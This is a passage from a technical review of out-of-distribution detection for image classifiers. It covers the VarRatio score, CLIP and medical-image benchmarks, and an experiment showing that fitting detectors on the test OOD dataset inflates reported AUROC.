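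VarRatio is Lee and Kang's own score. It takes the Mahalanobis distances from an image to all the class means, using normalised features as Mahalanobis++ does, and compares the smallest distance with the variance of the whole list:

VarRatio = ln(smallest distance) − ln(variance of the distances)

A higher score means a less familiar image. The score has no settings to tune and uses no OOD data. Its average AUROC was higher than that of Mahalanobis++ on all eleven ImageNet networks.

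Feature distances have a smaller advantage on CIFAR-100. Across six architectures, Mahalanobis++ had an AUROC of 81.2% on the far sets, compared with 75.0% for softmax confidence, but it did worse than softmax confidence on the near sets, with 75.4% compared with 78.1%.

None of these results cover constant or noise inputs. Lee and Kang use the NINCO photographs but not the unit tests that accompany them, although Müller and Hein had run those tests on modern networks a year earlier. Normalising features removed the unit-test failures in Müller and Hein's examples. VarRatio builds on normalised features, which is a reason to expect it to pass the tests but doesn't show that it does.

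### Vision-language models and medical images

A vision-language model such as CLIP can classify images without training on ImageNet. It compares an image with a caption for each class, such as "A photo of a" followed by the class name, and picks the closest match. Bitterwolf and colleagues (2023) tested two CLIP models, and the larger one passed all 17 unit tests when they applied softmax to the similarities but failed 14 when they used the highest similarity itself. A plausible explanation is that plain and noisy images resemble every caption about equally, since softmax cancels any amount common to all the similarities.

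CLIP passed the unit tests but was not good at rejecting unfamiliar photographs. With softmax, its FPR95 on NINCO was 67.1%, compared with 27.5% for the best ordinary classifier. The CLIP models were also less accurate, at 74.3% for the larger one, and these results are weak evidence about newer vision-language models.

*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) uses medical images to test 24 scores that work with an already trained classifier. The three classifiers identify dividing cells in tissue samples, surgical instruments in videos, and signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. The 14 datasets include surgery frames filled with smoke, scans from another machine, brains with tumours, and scans of the heart and abdomen.

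Gutbrod and colleagues conclude that findings from natural images do not carry over to medical images, and that the top method on a natural-image benchmark is likely to be a poor choice for medical use. They also disagree with the full-spectrum version of OpenOOD v1.5, which counts altered images of known classes as ID. *OpenMIBOOD* measures separately whether a detector flags these images, since a hospital may want a warning when a new scanner makes the classifier unreliable.

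*OpenMIBOOD* has no constant or noise sets, so it leaves out some plausible faults, such as a blank frame or a scan with wrongly scaled values. Gutbrod and colleagues discuss an earlier medical study that lists badly preprocessed inputs as one of three kinds of input that a detector should reject.

They also split each OOD dataset into a validation part, for tuning a score's settings, and a test part. The two parts share no images, but tuning a score on images from the same source can still improve its test results.

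### Seeing the test dataset in advance

Lee and Kang measured how large this benefit is. They split the ID images and each OOD dataset into two halves, then fitted every score twice:

1. For the "reported" result, they fitted the score on one half of the ID images and one half of the OOD dataset that they were about to test.
2. For the "held-out" result, they used the same ID images but replaced the OOD half with halves of all the other OOD datasets.
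3. They evaluated both versions on the same remaining images.

The difference between the two versions is inflation that comes entirely from having seen other images from the test dataset, since both versions learned from ID and OOD images and neither saw the images used for evaluation.

The table shows AUROC in percent. The fitted scores range from a single constant to a neural network. The constant weights the variance, which is subtracted from the smallest class distance. The scores in the middle rows combine 13 summary numbers, such as the smallest distance, the energy and the gap between the two highest logits. Those in the last rows use all the classifier's features.

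| What the score fits | ImageNet, reported | ImageNet, held out | CIFAR-100, reported | CIFAR-100, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (VarRatio) | 89.13 | 89.13 | 80.84 | 80.84 |
| One constant, chosen on a designated validation set | 89.40 | 89.41 | 80.74 | 80.73 |
| One constant, chosen on the test dataset | 89.91 | 89.39 | 82.28 | 80.75 |
| Linear, 13 summary numbers | 92.09 | 90.15 | 85.23 | 80.42 |
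| Neural network, 13 summary numbers | 93.37 | 89.84 | 87.62 | 79.77 |
| Linear, all features | 98.91 | 91.65 | 94.51 | 74.70 |
| Neural network, all features | 99.08 | 91.41 | 94.21 | 74.54 |

On ImageNet, a linear fit on all the features beats VarRatio by 2.5 points on an unseen dataset, although it looks almost perfect before that test, with an apparent gain of 9.8 points. On CIFAR-100, it does 6.1 points worse than VarRatio on an unseen dataset, despite an apparent gain of 13.7 points, so a user would do better without fitting.

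The gap is even wider at a fixed threshold. On ImageNet, the linear fit's FPR95 rose from the reported 4.98% to 35.32% on unseen datasets. On CIFAR-100, it rose from 26.20% to 79.84%, so a detector expected to miss about a quarter of unfamiliar images would miss about four in five.

Choosing a single constant on one designated validation set did not inflate the results, which is reassuring because this is common practice in the field. The designated sets, OpenImage-O for ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet for CIFAR-100, are also among the test sets, but this overlap evidently did little harm here. A single constant can still inflate results if it is chosen on each test dataset in turn, which inflated the CIFAR-100 result by 1.5 points.

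### Learning the dataset instead of unfamiliarity

For a linear score, the inflation has a simple geometric explanation, which starts with the vector from the average ID feature vector to the average for an OOD dataset. The length of this vector is measured relative to the ordinary spread of the features.

1. A score fitted on the test dataset can point straight along that dataset's arrow. It separates the two groups by the arrow's full length.
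2. A score fitted on other datasets points along their average arrow. If this is at an angle θ to the test dataset's arrow, the separation is only the length multiplied by cos θ.
3. The loss of separation is therefore length × (1 − cos θ).

Suppose the arrow has length 2 and the features are normally distributed. The fit that includes the dataset has an AUROC of 92.1%. If the other datasets lie at 60° to the arrow, the held-out fit has a separation of 1 and an AUROC of 76.0%. If they lie in nearly the same direction as the arrow, with a cosine of 0.9, the held-out fit has an AUROC of 89.8%, only 2.3 points lower than the fit that includes the dataset.

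Lee and Kang compared this formula with the measured loss of separation in 274 combinations of network and fitted input. The correlation was 0.975, although the formula overestimated the loss for the largest fits and underestimated it for the smallest.

The angle depends mostly on whether the score can use information about which known class an image resembles. Suppose the OOD images used for fitting are mostly fur seals. A score with access to all the features can learn to treat images close to "sea lion" as suspicious. This works very well on other fur seals, but it doesn't help with doughnuts, which lie near "bagel", and it may reject real sea lions. A score based only on how close the nearest class is, not on which class it is, can't learn this shortcut.

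Lee and Kang tested the idea by changing only whether each distance could be matched to its class. For each ImageNet image, they listed its distances to the thousand class means, plus one measure of the feature vector's overall size. One linear score received the distances in class order. Another received the same distances sorted by size, which hides the class each one belongs to. The inflation was 8.33 points with class order and 3.11 with sorting. On CIFAR-100, it was 16.83 and 6.83. Class order led to more inflation on all 17 networks.

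This also separates the effect from ordinary overfitting, in which a model with too many adjustable parameters memorises its training examples. Lee and Kang enlarged a neural network on the 13 summary numbers to about 540,000 parameters, compared with 13 for the linear score. The inflation grew by only 1.61 points, and the held-out AUROC fell by 0.34. Fitting the linear score with class labels had a much larger effect.

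SSB-hard could make the held-out scores on ImageNet look worse than they would with a clean collection. It supplies 55.6% of all the OOD images, so it dominates the fit whenever another dataset is held out for testing, and many of its images aren't really unfamiliar. But its size is not the main cause of the inflation for the distances in class order, which fell only from 8.33 to 7.81 points when Lee and Kang gave every dataset equal weight.

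More varied outliers help. The inflation fell as Lee and Kang added datasets to the held-out fit, and it was still falling when they had none left to add. This agrees with the earlier results on natural images, where a large collection of photographs helped Meinke and colleagues' classifiers more than uniform noise helped Elflein's. Each benchmark in Lee and Kang's experiment has only five or six OOD datasets, too few to show how much variety a fitted score would need before its reported result could be trusted on a new source.
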